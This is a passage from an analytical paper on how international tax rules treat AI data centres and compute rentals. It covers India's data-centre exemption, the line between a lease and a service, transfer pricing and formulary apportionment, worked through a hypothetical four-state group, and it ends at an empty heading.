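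The Indian government responded in its February 2026 budget with a tax exemption that runs until 31 March 2047. Himanshu Parekh, a tax partner at KPMG India, said in Business Today's *Budget 2026 govt clarifies data centre tax holiday* (2026) that the exemption was meant to avoid disputes over whether storing software or data in an Indian data centre could create a permanent establishment.

The Finance Act 2026 exempts from tax the income a foreign company earns by procuring services from a qualifying Indian data centre. An annex to the amending bill, Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026), gives the original conditions. The central government had to approve the foreign company by a published notification. The company could not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure or resources, and it had to make all sales to users in India through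 an Indian reseller. The data centre needed its own notification, and an Indian company had to own and operate it.

India still taxes the local companies. *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists two sources of taxable profit: the data centre operator's services to the foreign company and the reseller's sales to Indian customers. Where the operator and the foreign company belong to the same group, the government proposed a *safe harbour* of 15% on cost, a profit margin that officials accept without detailed checks if the company meets the conditions. Under it, an operator with yearly costs of €1 billion would declare €150 million of profit in India, however much its foreign affiliate earned from selling the computing abroad.

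Because of the condition on ownership, the exemption depends on the form of the contract, even if the same servers would run the same work in the same hall. Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* concludes that a foreign company would lose the exemption under *colocation*, where it brings its own servers and buys only space and support. If the Indian operator supplies the servers as well, the foreign company can qualify.

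Because of this condition, India also gave up less than the length of the exemption suggests. A foreign company that neither owns nor operates the servers would often have no permanent establishment under the OECD's guidance anyway. But Indian courts and officials have taken a broader view of disposal, as the MasterCard and Hyatt cases show, and the exemption protects a company even where they might find a permanent establishment. Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026) still argue in *Rewiring digital nexus* that the new regime leaves several questions unresolved.

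Parliament relaxed the conditions within months. Companies had objected to the notifications, which reminded some of the "licence raj", India's former system of extensive business permits, according to KPMG's *A silent resolve in tax policy* (2026). The amending law removed both notifications and allowed the Indian operator to lease the data centre instead of owning it. It received presidential assent on 17 August 2026 and applies from 1 April, according to India Briefing's *India's Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026 Explained* (2026). The reseller condition and the bans on foreign ownership and operation remain, and the government can still prescribe further conditions for data centres.

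According to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026), Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had argued that a company's tax position should not depend on which entity an approval named. It preferred conditions written into the law. The AI Diffusion Rule raised the same problem for the example group's last 10,000 chips in C.

In explaining why it gave up the claim, the government said that countries were competing for data-centre projects. Its Press Information Bureau put investment already under way in Indian data centres at nearly $70 billion, with another $90 billion announced. A host state in this position may prefer a data centre and a modest taxable margin to a large but disputed claim on foreign profits.

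Under a compute cap, a host would have even more reason to give up its claim. When India exempts a foreign company's profit, the company's home state can still tax it and may collect more, because it has no Indian tax to credit. But if C stopped counting the 60,000 chips, no other state would have to add them to its own total. A compute agreement would therefore have to prevent a host from waiving its count unless another state counted the chips instead.

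### Nexus without presence

None of these rules gives State D a claim, although half the group's revenue comes from there. According to the OECD, its members hold that a state should not tax a foreigner's income from services performed outside its territory merely because the customer lives there or uses the result there. The UN Model gives states somewhat broader rights to tax services. Under that model, a company can have a permanent establishment if its employees or other personnel provide services in a country for more than 183 days in twelve months (United Nations, 2023). An automated cloud service sends no personnel to State D, so this rule gives D no claim either.

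In the early 2000s, an OECD advisory group considered alternative tax rules for electronic commerce, including a "virtual permanent establishment", but did not recommend such a change. In 2018, India unilaterally added *significant economic presence* to its domestic law. Since 2021 the thresholds have been 20 million rupees in yearly payments (then about $270,000) or 300,000 users in India with whom the company regularly deals. A foreign company that exceeds either threshold can owe Indian tax without having an office or a server there. But India's treaties require a permanent establishment, and taxpayers can rely on the treaty where it is more favourable. The rule therefore mainly affects companies from countries that have no tax treaty with India.

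The European Commission proposed a similar test in March 2018. A company would have had a *significant digital presence* in a member state if its digital services there brought in more than €7 million a year, had more than 100,000 users or involved more than 3,000 business contracts. The proposal needed unanimous support from the member states and never received it.

In the same year, the United States dropped a physical-presence requirement for sales tax among its own states. South Dakota required out-of-state sellers to collect its tax if, in a year, they delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state or made at least 200 separate sales there. Earlier Supreme Court decisions had let states impose this duty only on sellers with a physical presence in the state. The Court overruled those decisions by five votes to four in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. It compared a furniture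 seller with a few items in a small South Dakota warehouse to one with a large warehouse just across the border and a sophisticated website. Under the old rule, only the first had to collect the tax, even if the second sold far more in the state.

The group's sales in A, C and D, including €20 billion in D, would pass all of these monetary thresholds. The thresholds establish only that each state has a claim. That was enough in *Wayfair* because South Dakota taxed individual sales, and each delivery had one destination. The group's profit and stock of chips are not already divided among states, and one chip may serve customers in A, C and D within the same hour. If the agreement gives D a claim to compute based on its customers, it must also measure the size of that claim, for example by D's 50% share of the chip-hours, and subtract the same amount from the other states' counts.

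## Service or equipment lease: classifying the rental of compute

The example group has no permanent establishment in State D, but D may still be able to tax it if payments from customers there count as royalties for the use of equipment. Tax authorities may classify a payment for computing as rent, a service fee or a royalty, and each classification gives a different state the right to tax it.

### One payment, three states

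Suppose a customer in D rents 5,000 of the chips in C from the parent in A. At the group's average revenue of €400,000 per chip, the customer pays €2 billion a year.

Under US law, rent arises where the equipment is used, which would normally be C, where the chip is installed. A service fee arises where the provider performs the service, so A and C could each claim part of it. Under the UN Model, a royalty generally arises where the payer is resident, which is D.

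The UN Model includes payments for the use of "industrial, commercial or scientific equipment" in its definition of royalties. The OECD removed equipment rentals from its own definition in 1992, and treaties that follow the newer text normally treat them as business profits. Under such a treaty, D could tax the payments only if the group had a permanent establishment there. Under a treaty based on the UN Model, D may tax the gross payment up to a rate the two governments negotiate. At 10%, D would collect €200 million, which is a third of the roughly €600 million in profit that the group earns on the payment at its 30% margin.

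If the contract were for a service instead, D would usually get nothing unless its treaty had a separate article on service fees, a subject that UN negotiators are now working on. The three governments may also classify the payment differently. C could treat it as rent, D as a royalty and A as a service fee, and each could claim that the €2 billion arose in its own territory. In a compute agreement, the same disagreement would add the 5,000 chips to three national totals.

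### Telling a lease from a service

In 1984 the US Congress listed six factors for identifying leases that companies had labelled as service contracts. A contract looks more like a lease if the customer possesses the equipment, controls it or has a significant economic interest in it. It also looks more like a lease if the provider bears little financial risk if the contract is not performed, does not use the equipment for other customers at the same time, or charges little more than the equipment's rental value.

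Courts also asked whether the provider could replace the equipment with something comparable, whether the equipment was part of a larger operation that the provider ran, and whether the customer paid for work done or for time. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) combined both sets of questions into nine factors for cloud computing in a proposed regulation, *Classification of Cloud Transactions and Transactions Involving Digital Content* (2019). No factor was decisive, and the regulation would classify each cloud transaction as either a lease or a service, even if it had features of both.

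The table applies the main factors to three products. A *virtual machine* is a software-defined computer that runs on part of a provider's server. A *token* is a small piece of text, and AI companies usually charge for access to a model by the token.

| Factor | Dedicated cluster, multi-year contract | Virtual machines on demand | Model access by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Provider | Provider | Provider |
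| Control | Customer chooses the work, provider maintains the chips | Mostly provider | Provider |
| Risk of damage or failure | Depends on the contract | Provider | Provider |
| Right to substitute chips | Depends on the contract | Provider | Provider |
| Exclusive use | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Price | Often a fixed sum per month | By the hour or second of use | By output |
| Likely label | Service, but open to dispute | Service | Service |

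Access to a model is the clearest case of a service. The customer sends and receives text without knowing which chips processed it. Virtual machines are nearly as clear, because the provider decides which server runs each one and can move it to another. Although the customer pays by the hour, the bill also depends on how much capacity the customer uses, and the IRS regarded a fee based on computing power as a sign of a service.

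The IRS also considered an example of dedicated servers, in which a provider reserved certain servers for one customer for the length of the contract. Exclusive use suggested a lease, but the other factors outweighed it. The provider kept the servers in its own building, had the sole right to replace or alter them and bore the risk of damage. The customer did not benefit if running costs fell, and the price was well above the servers' rental value.

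An AI developer's contract could differ on several of these points by reserving the chips for most of their useful life, forbidding the provider to replace them without consent, and passing the electricity bill on to the developer. A close comparison is the time charter in shipping, under which the owner supplies and crews a ship and the customer decides where it goes. The customer of a dedicated cluster also directs equipment that someone else's staff keep running. In *Tidewater v. United States* (2009), a federal appeals court classified time charters as leases, and the IRS announced that it disagreed.

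### The American rules of January 2025

In their final regulations (Federal Register, 2025), the US Treasury and the IRS stopped weighing these factors and classified every cloud transaction as a service. A *cloud transaction* is one in which a person obtains "on-demand network access to computer hardware, digital content" or similar resources. Several commenters had said they could not identify a realistic cloud transaction that would be a lease, and neither could the Treasury. The Treasury also expected a fixed rule to be easier to comply with and enforce.

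The officials changed the example of the dedicated servers to show how broadly the rule applies. In the revised example, the servers are at the customer's site, and the provider may not use them for anyone else. The contract is still for a service, because the provider owns and operates the servers and the customer reaches them through the provider's network. If the provider only supplied a server, the regulations would not apply and the contract would be classified under the older factors.

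All three products in the table are therefore services under the new rules. The definition doesn't explain "on-demand", but the example makes it hard to argue that a cluster reserved for five years falls outside the term. A contract that combines computing with other elements, such as downloaded software, receives a single classification based on what mainly benefits the customer.

The regulations apply only to certain international provisions of the tax code, for tax years beginning on or after 14 January 2025. A contract could therefore be classified as a service under those provisions and as a lease under others. The Treasury has asked for comments on whether to extend the classification to the whole code.

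### Locating a cloud service by formula

Income from services arises where the provider performs them, but the US tax code does not explain where an automated cloud service is performed. In the same issue of the Federal Register (2025), the Treasury proposed a formula based on three kinds of cost:

US share = (I_US + P_US + T_US) ÷ (I + P + T)

I is the *intangible property factor*, the sum of the year's research spending on the product line, royalties and some amortisation. The provider splits I between the United States and other countries according to the pay of its research staff in each. P is the *personnel factor*, the pay of the technical staff who deliver the service and of their immediate managers, excluding executives, lawyers and salespeople. T is the *tangible property factor*, the yearly depreciation or rental cost of the equipment, split according to where the equipment is.

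The proposal gives the example of a company with $800 million in gross income from online software (the units of the original amounts are unspecified).

| Factor | Worldwide cost | US part |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible property | $360 million | $180 million |
| Personnel | $400 million | $100 million |
| Tangible property | $140 million | $80 million |
| Total | $900 million | $360 million |

The US share is 360 ÷ 900, or 40%, so $320 million of the income arises in the United States. If the company moved all its American servers abroad and its costs stayed the same, the share would fall to 31%. If it kept the servers and moved its American researchers abroad, the share would fall to 20%. The formula is meant to show where a company's resources and staff produce a service, so it would be a poor measure of where compute is located.

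The customer's location does not matter under this approach, so State D would get nothing. The Treasury relied on a case from the early 1940s about Piedras Negras Broadcasting, a radio company in Mexico. Its programmes were mainly for listeners in the United States, and American advertisers provided almost all its income. The courts still held that the income arose in Mexico, where the company had its staff and equipment.

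The formula also applies to one company at a time, so the label on contracts within a group matters. Suppose State A is the United States and the parent there signs all the customer contracts, worth €40 billion. It spends €3 billion on research and €1 billion on technical staff, all in A, and pays the subsidiary in B €4 billion to lease the 100,000 chips. Since 40% of the chips are in A, €1.6 billion of the lease payment counts towards A, and A's share is (3 + 1 + 1.6) ÷ 8, or 70%.

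Now suppose the parent leases only the 40,000 chips in A and buys computing from the affiliate in C as a service. The parent no longer owns or leases any equipment in C, so its tangible property factor falls to €1.6 billion, all of it in A. A's share of the parent's income rises to 100%, although no chips have moved. The affiliate would apply the formula to its own income, but that income would be whatever fee the group had set.

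Nearly all the commenters who discussed this point favoured looking at one company at a time. One objected that this could understate US income when US companies do most of the development but a foreign affiliate signs the contracts. The Treasury kept the simpler company-by-company approach but noted that it could still correct prices charged between companies in a group. It also proposed an anti-abuse rule for arrangements designed to reduce US tax, and asked whether operating costs such as electricity should count in the tangible property factor.

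The formula is still a proposal. The NYSBA Tax Section (2025), a body of New York tax lawyers, sent the government a report on it in April 2025. The IRS scheduled a hearing for 17 July even though the Trump administration had largely paused new tax regulations (Thomson Reuters, *IRS makes a move on cloud transaction sourcing rule*). A few days before the hearing date, a senior IRS lawyer said the agency would revisit several decisions in the package (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Eyes Changes to Proposed Cloud-Computing Rules, Official Says*, 2025). Some business groups wanted the IRS to withdraw the package, but the lawyer argued that having rules would help with audits and compliance.

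The formula was not among the 105 projects in the Treasury Department's *2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* (2025), which covered the year to June 2026. Without a final formula, companies have to apply the general rule on the place of performance themselves.

### India's royalty cases

India's domestic law, like the UN Model, includes payments for the use of equipment in its definition of royalties. In 2011 the Delhi High Court limited that definition in a case about Asia Satellite, a Hong Kong company whose satellites carried television channels to viewers in India. The court held that the channels' payments were not royalties, because the company kept control of its satellites.

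India's Parliament responded in 2012 with an amendment backdated to 1976. Under the amended definition, a payment can be a royalty even if the payer does not possess, control or directly use the equipment, and even if the equipment is outside India. Possession and control, two of the main factors that American law uses to identify a lease, are therefore irrelevant under the Indian definition.

Courts then disagreed about how far this definition affected treaties. In 2013 the Madras High Court held that Indian customers' payments to Verizon's Singapore company for private data lines were royalties. In 2016 the Delhi High Court ruled in another satellite case that Parliament could not change a treaty's meaning by amending its own statute. The Supreme Court followed similar reasoning in a 2021 case about software.

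Cloud providers have benefited from the narrower reading of treaties. In 2020 a tax tribunal in Mumbai ruled that payments to Rackspace, an American hosting company, were not royalties because its customers neither possessed nor controlled the servers. A Delhi tribunal ruled the same way for Amazon Web Services in 2023, and the Delhi High Court upheld that ruling in May 2025.

Tax officials had also argued, as a fallback, that Amazon's fees were for technical services. Under India's treaty with the United States, such fees are generally taxable in India only if the provider "makes available" technical knowledge or skill that the customer can later use without the provider's help. A customer who runs software on Amazon's servers does not learn how to run a cloud business. Amazon's services were also standardised, so officials might have a better case against a provider that builds a cluster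 for one customer.

A provider from a country without a tax treaty with India cannot rely on these rulings in the same way and is still subject to the 2012 definition. American companies have complained about such differences. Two commenters told the US Treasury that some jurisdictions tax income from reselling online software as royalties. The Treasury added an example that classifies such income as income from services, but the example does not bind other governments.

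### Would the renter count as the holder?

A compute agreement could count leased chips toward the customer's state, because the customer in effect holds them, and all other chips toward the provider's state. The distinction between a lease and a service would matter a great deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

Under the American classification, the two companies would hold almost none of their rented chips, because even servers reserved for one customer and installed on its premises remain part of the provider's service. Under India's 2012 definition, a customer with a few virtual machines might count as a user of equipment. Neither result suits a limit on training large models, because the customer of a dedicated cluster can decide to start a training run, while someone renting a few virtual machines cannot do so on any serious scale.

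The older factors would come closer to identifying that customer, but lawyers could draft contracts to avoid them. A contract for 5,000 chips for a year and a contract for 43.8 million chip-hours to be used evenly over that year provide the same computing, yet only the first clearly charges for time. The parties could also let the provider replace any chip with a comparable one and sell any hours the customer leaves idle. A customer that uses every hour would lose nothing by agreeing to the resale clause. A transfer of risk is harder to fake, because a provider that might lose money if the cluster fails will charge more.

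Under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard on leases, a supplier's right to substitute equipment prevents a contract from being a lease only if the supplier can use the right in practice and would gain from doing so. A compute agreement could adopt this test, but inspectors would then have to judge the economics of each contract.

The US Treasury faced a similar problem with downloaded software. Under the previous rule, income from a sale arose where title passed, and sellers could choose that place in the contract with no practical consequences. The final regulations instead use the buyer's billing address, with an exception for cases such as a buyer who rents a post office box abroad to avoid tax. The Treasury was less concerned about physical goods, because the place where title passes determines who bears the loss if they are lost or damaged in transit. Chips are physical goods,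 but if they stay in their racks when one subsidiary transfers title to another, there is no transit risk, and the subsidiaries can choose where title passes as easily as they could for a download.

An agreement could avoid the classification by measuring how much computing a customer is entitled to use. The American export rule of November 2026 does this with a threshold of 12 million TPP. If the 5,000 chips were equivalent to H100s, they would come to about 79 million TPP, well above the threshold whether the contract was a lease or a service. The agreement would have to add up purchases across providers and related companies, or a customer could stay under the threshold by splitting its order. It would also have to assign chips without a large customer to a default state, and inspectors would need access to the providers' contracts to identify those chips.

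## Transfer pricing: legal owner, economic owner and compute leased within a group

After tax officials classify a payment within a group as rent or a service fee, they must still check the amount, because the group set it. In the example group, the parent in A, the chip owner in B and the data centre operator in C all charge one another. Those charges determine how much of the €12 billion profit each state can tax, and outsiders can rarely see them. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found it unclear how the location of data centres translates into the profits companies report in the United States, or how far internal prices affect those profits.

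### How officials find an arm's length price

The OECD's Transfer Pricing Guidelines (2022) describe the arm's length principle as the international consensus on pricing within groups and explain how to apply it. Officials first establish what the companies do for each other, starting from the contract. If the companies behave differently from what the contract says, officials price the behaviour. For example, the contract might make the affiliate in C responsible for finding customers for its 60,000 chips. If the parent instead pays for the full capacity every year, whether or not anyone uses it, officials would treat the affiliate as a contractor with a guaranteed customer.

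Next they carry out a *functional analysis*, comparing each company's activities, assets and risks, much as they do for a permanent establishment. The affiliate supplies power, cooling, repairs and security. The parent designs the cloud service, finds the customers and loses money if demand falls, so it should expect to earn more.

Officials then choose a method. The Guidelines offer five.

| Method | What officials compare | Possible use in the example group |
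|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | The price independent firms charge for the same thing | Rent for the chips |
| Resale price | The gross margin of an independent distributor | A sales company reselling the parent's computing |
| Cost plus | The mark-up an independent supplier adds to its costs | Data centre services in C |
| Transactional net margin | An independent firm's operating profit relative to its costs, sales or assets | Data centre services in C |
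| Profit split | The way independent partners would divide a joint profit | Parent and affiliate, if both contribute something unusual |

Countries need not write these methods into law. According to the OECD, Australia's statute names none of them and requires whichever method is "the most appropriate and reliable".

The first method is more practical for chips than for patents, because cloud providers publish hourly prices. The earlier example's lease charge of €40,000 per chip per year is about €4.57 an hour, which officials could compare with those prices. But the published price also covers electricity, the building and the provider's software, and large customers negotiate their own terms, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out. Officials would have to adjust for these differences, often without seeing the negotiated contracts.

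For the affiliate's services, officials would more likely use cost plus:

Charge = C × (1 + m)

C is the affiliate's cost and m is the mark-up. To find m, officials look for independent companies that do similar work and calculate the mark-ups from their accounts, which usually gives a range. Ashurst's *Tax and data centres*, a law firm's guide to audits, warns that officials now reject older comparisons with traditional colocation sites if the data centre runs AI chips for a global business.

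### 60% of the chips and 2.5% of the profit

If the affiliate in C spends €2 billion a year on running the data centre and adds a 15% markup, the rate in India's safe harbour, it charges €2.3 billion and earns €0.3 billion. That is 2.5% of the group's profit, although C hosts 60% of the group's chips. If customers began paying more for AI and the group's profit doubled, C's share would fall to 1.25%, because the affiliate's costs would not have changed.

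If comparable operators earned between 8% and 20% on cost, the affiliate could defend any profit from €160 million to €400 million. The definition of cost matters even more. The €2 billion leaves out the chips, which belong to the subsidiary in B. If the affiliate leased all 60,000 of them for €2.4 billion and added 15% to the rent as well, its profit would rise to €660 million. The group would argue that the affiliate passes the rent on to the parent, and the Guidelines allow companies to pass on some costs without a mark-up. C's taxable profit could therefore more than double or stay the same, depending on whether officials treat the rent as such a cost.

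The OECD is revising the Guidelines' chapter on services within a group. It published a draft on 1 June 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation on intra-group services*, and it hopes to finish by 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027* (2026).

### Australia's case for a larger share

A cost-plus margin suits a *routine* activity, one that many independent firms could perform equally well. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) doubts that large data centres are routine. In her speech *Key Developments in tax administration in Australia*, ATO deputy commissioner Saint (2024) complained that some multinationals describe their Australian data centres as providing "low value services" to the rest of the group. She argued that the centres are more valuable because their location shortens delays for local users and meets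 requirements on data security and sovereignty. According to Ashurst, German officials take a similar view even of sites with few staff.

The ATO's published figures explain some of its interest. Microsoft's Australian data centre subsidiary reported income of A$2.3 billion in 2024–25 and paid no tax, according to Information Age's *The data centre giants paying no tax in Australia* (2026). But the ATO said that companies can owe nothing for legitimate reasons, such as accounting losses, and the independent Australian operator AirTrunk also paid no tax, so the figures don't prove that Microsoft's internal prices were wrong.

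Bertram and Wilmore (2025), in *Fundamental and valuable*, object that the ATO often values the Australian contribution without comparing it with the worldwide business. They are lawyers at a firm that defends multinationals in such disputes, but the objection has some merit. If C followed the Australian reasoning and claimed a tenth of the example group's profit for the site, it would tax €1.2 billion instead of €0.3 billion. A would have little reason to give up the extra €0.9 billion, so both states might tax it. If every state valued its own contribution in isolation, their claims could add up to more than the group's whole profit, just as the four states' claims in the first section added up to more than the number of chips.

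### Legal and economic ownership

Before the BEPS project, a group could move profit by assigning patents and business risks to a member company with hardly any staff. The OECD's *Aligning Transfer Pricing Outcomes with Value Creation, Actions 8-10* (2015) revised the OECD Transfer Pricing Guidelines to stop this. The revisions covered intangible assets, contracts that assign risk to a company that does not manage it, and companies that supply money but do little else.

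Under the revised Guidelines, a company may keep the profit from taking a risk only if it controls the risk and has the financial capacity to bear it. *Control* means that the company's own staff can decide whether to take the risk and how to respond to it, and actually make those decisions. Formally approving decisions made elsewhere is not enough. *Financial capacity* means having the money to absorb a loss or being able to raise it. If the company named in the contract fails either condition, officials assign the risk to a group company that meets both.

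For intangible assets, officials also examine who develops, enhances, maintains, protects and exploits the asset. Tax advisers call these functions DEMPE. The legal owner of a patent may collect the income from it, but must pay the other group companies for what they contributed. If the owner contributed nothing but legal title, it may keep none of the profit. Advisers often call the companies entitled to the profit the *economic owners*.

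An AI model can have several economic owners. In *Proactive AI governance needed for international tax challenges, experts say*, Shaw reports on a briefing where advisers at Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, said that transfer pricing analysis becomes difficult when different group companies supply data, fine-tune the model or monitor it. A group also has to separate routine maintenance from work that creates value, and it needs evidence of who funded and controlled the model's development.

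The DEMPE analysis applies only to intangible assets. A company that owns physical equipment can ordinarily earn a market rent from it, so if ownership were the only consideration, the subsidiary in B could keep its income from the chips. But the rules on risk apply to dealings in any kind of asset. The owner of AI chips faces the risk that they will stand idle or that newer chips will make them obsolete sooner than expected. If staff in A decide which chips to buy, how to use them and when to replace them, the parent controls those risks even though the subsidiary in B holds title.

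### What B keeps when A decides

In this example, the subsidiary in B paid €10 billion for the 100,000 chips and writes them off over five years, at €2 billion a year. It leases them to the parent for €4 billion a year, so it earns €2 billion, a sixth of the group's profit. B has none of the chips and 5% of the staff. How much of this profit the subsidiary may keep depends on what those staff do. The rates of return in the table are invented, but EY (2022) notes that the 2022 Guidelines include guidance on calculating such rates.

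| Role of the subsidiary in B | Return it may keep | Its profit | Profit moved to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses, leases out and replaces the chips, and can absorb the losses | Market rent | €2.0 billion | None |
| Controls only the financial risk of funding the purchase | 7% of the €10 billion | €0.7 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Supplies the money but leaves every decision to A | Risk-free rate of 3% | €0.3 billion | €1.7 billion |

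Legal title stays in B in all three cases, and the chips do not move. The correction also leaves profit in C unchanged, since the affiliate there still earns €0.3 billion. The rules on control move profit from the legal owner's state to the state where people make the decisions, which may not be where the equipment is.

The group could respond by transferring to B the executives who buy the chips and giving them real authority. That is harder than signing a contract, because some people have to relocate and the parent has to let them decide, but it is much easier than moving 60,000 chips to another data centre.

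### How much profit still moves

Economists cannot observe shifted profit directly, so they infer it. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, compared foreign-owned companies with local ones in each country. In most countries, foreign-owned companies earned slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local ones, but in tax havens they earned several times as much. The economists treated the excess as shifted profit and estimated it at more than $600 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profit that multinationals made outside their home countries.

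The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre directed by Zucman, put the figure for 2022 at about $1 trillion, or 35%. The proportion had barely changed since the OECD published its BEPS reports. It might have risen without the BEPS reforms, but the estimates don't show a large fall.

Other researchers dispute figures of this size. The method counts all of the excess profit of a company in a low-tax state as shifted, but the company may be unusually profitable for reasons other than tax. *Double Counting Accounting* (Blouin and Robinson, 2020) found that, in the American data many studies use, the same profit can appear in the accounts of two foreign subsidiaries when one owns the other. Correcting for this cut one estimate of the United States' losses from 30–45% of its corporate tax revenue to 4–8%. The economist Kimberly Clausing replied that data without this flaw still indicated large losses.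 The OECD had estimated in 2015 that governments worldwide lost between $100 billion and $240 billion a year, or 4–10% of corporate tax revenue.

Data on individual companies are improving. In November 2026 the ATO published its first country-by-country reports from large businesses. According to ITEP's *New Australian Data Shed Even More Light on Tax Avoidance*, they show that Apple booked a quarter of its worldwide profit in Singapore, where it had 3% of its revenue and 2% of its employees. Saint gave a similar comparison for Australia as a whole. China accounted for 27% of Australia's trade but only 3% of its dealings between related companies, while Singapore accounted for 34% of those dealings and was not among Australia's three largest trading partners. Officials can use such gaps to decide where to look, but not to establish which internal price is wrong.

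### Fifteen years over one transfer

Tax officials may have to go to court to correct a price. In 2005 Amazon transferred the European rights to its technology, brand and customer data to a subsidiary in Luxembourg for about $255 million. The IRS valued them at about $3.6 billion. The US Tax Court mostly sided with Amazon in 2017, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. Much of the dispute was about whether the price should include things that Amazon could not have sold separately, such as the experience of its workforce, and the courts held that it should not under the rules in force in 2005.

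The IRS had tightened those rules in 2009, and Facebook's dispute was the first to test the new version. In September 2010 Facebook agreed with its Irish subsidiary to share the cost of developing its platform. The subsidiary received the rights for every country except the United States and Canada and had to pay the parent for what the parent had already developed. Facebook valued this contribution at $6.3 billion and the IRS at $19.945 billion. In the US Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), Judge Cary Douglas Pugh accepted the IRS's method but rejected three of its main inputs: the revenue forecasts, the discount rate and the value of the subsidiary's best alternative to the deal.

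The ruling brought the two sides much closer, but they still disagreed on the calculation. In August 2025 Facebook calculated $7.79 billion and the IRS $8.24 billion, and both went back to the judge, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* reported that a separate petition covering two other tax years was also open.

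Microsoft's dispute with the IRS shows that tax officials may wait years just to obtain evidence. The IRS went to court for documents about how the company had divided its profits, and almost three years after the last motions the judge had still not ruled, according to Fortune (2023). The judge then sided with the IRS and found that tax avoidance was "a significant purpose, if not the sole purpose" of the transactions. In October 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the IRS was seeking at least $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, according to a separate Fortune article (2023). The company said that it had followed the rules and would appeal.

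### Counting chips by control

A compute agreement could adopt the control test without transfer pricing, because counting chips requires no valuation. Facebook and the IRS spent most of their fifteen-year dispute arguing about the value of a unique asset. If staff in A make the decisions, all 100,000 chips count toward A and none toward B, regardless of who holds legal title. C's count would also be zero, despite the 60,000 chips on its territory. The test would therefore suit an agreement meant to restrain whoever directs the computing, but not one that relied mainly on host states for enforcement.

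The drafters of an agreement on compute would have to specify which decision about the chips determines the state they count toward. The parent chooses the chips, the affiliate can switch them off, and a customer with a dedicated cluster decides what they compute. Tax officials can deal with divided control by allocating income to each company for its part, but they have no standard way to convert those parts into shares of the asset itself. An agreement on training large models might count chips toward the state of whichever company can assign them to a training run.

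Inspectors would then have to find out who that is. According to Ashurst, tax auditors already ask data centre companies for utilisation rates, the allocation of AI workloads and the types of chips installed, and interview engineers and purchasing managers. Inspectors under a compute agreement would want much the same information, and nearly all of it would come from the company. Ashurst advises clients to assemble "evidence files" in advance so that they can present their own account before auditors form one.

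Under a cap, A would also gain if the chips counted toward B, so A's government, which is best placed to question the parent's executives, would have the least reason to do so. A dispute as long as Facebook's would outlast the chips, which the example group writes off after five years.

Australia's *diverted profits tax* has made companies more cooperative. It applies a 40% rate to profits that a large group has artificially moved abroad, and the group must pay in full even while it disputes the assessment. Saint said the ATO had considered using the tax in more than 500 cases but had issued assessments in only two, and that companies had become more willing to change their structures. A similar rule for compute could count disputed chips toward the parent's state until the company proved that somebody else controlled them. This would give the parent's state a reason to obtain the records.

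The control test would also have to cover contracts between unrelated companies. Transfer pricing rules apply only to dealings between related companies, so if the example group sold its chips to outside investors and leased them back, tax officials would normally accept the price. In AI, it is already hard to tell which companies are related. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) reports that tax specialists think such ties could lead authorities to ask whether investor and customer are related. A compute agreement could avoid that question by applying the control test to every large contract for chips, whether or not the companies that signed it are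 related.

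## Formulary apportionment: dividing the whole by property, payroll and sales

Transfer pricing rules let tax officials correct the prices that companies in a group charge each other. Under *formulary apportionment*, officials instead disregard those prices, add up the profit of the whole business and divide it among places by a formula based on measurable factors. The League of Nations' Fiscal Committee accepted such methods only as a last resort, but American states have applied them to interstate companies for about a century.

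### The three factors

In 1957 a commission that drafts model state laws published a standard formula based on the ones that states had developed. Many states adopted it over the following decade, according to the Multistate Tax Commission (2020), an agency the states created to make their taxes more uniform. A state's share of the profit is the average of three fractions. For State C it would be:

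C's share = (P_C ÷ P + W_C ÷ W + S_C ÷ S) ÷ 3

P is the value of the business's property everywhere and P_C the part in State C. W is payroll and S is sales.

The Multistate Tax Commission's *Model Compact Article IV. Division of Income* (2015) defines each factor. Property means land, buildings and equipment that the business owns or rents and uses in the state, so patents and software do not count. Pay generally counts where the employee works. Sales count where the customer receives the goods or services.

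The example group's only property is chips, which all cost the same. The table shows the result when property, payroll and sales have equal weight, when sales count twice (the Commission's current recommendation), and when only sales count.

| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Payroll | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Sales | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
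| **Share, equal weights** | 50% | 1.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| **Share, sales counted twice** | 45% | 1.3% | 28.8% | 25% |
| **Share, sales alone** | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% |

With equal weights on property, payroll and sales, C could tax €3.8 billion of the €12 billion profit, compared with €0.3 billion under a cost-plus margin. B could tax €0.2 billion, because legal title to the chips no longer matters.

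The way property is valued can still distort the result. Owned property counts at its original cost, which for the example group is €100,000 per chip. Rented property counts at eight times the annual rent, a multiple better suited to warehouses than to chips that last five years. At the €40,000 annual rent used earlier, a rented chip would count as €320,000. If the group sold the 60,000 chips in C to an outside investor and rented them back, C's share of the property would rise from 60% to 83%. A compute agreement could avoid this by counting chips or their performance instead of their value.

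### Dividing 100,000 chips

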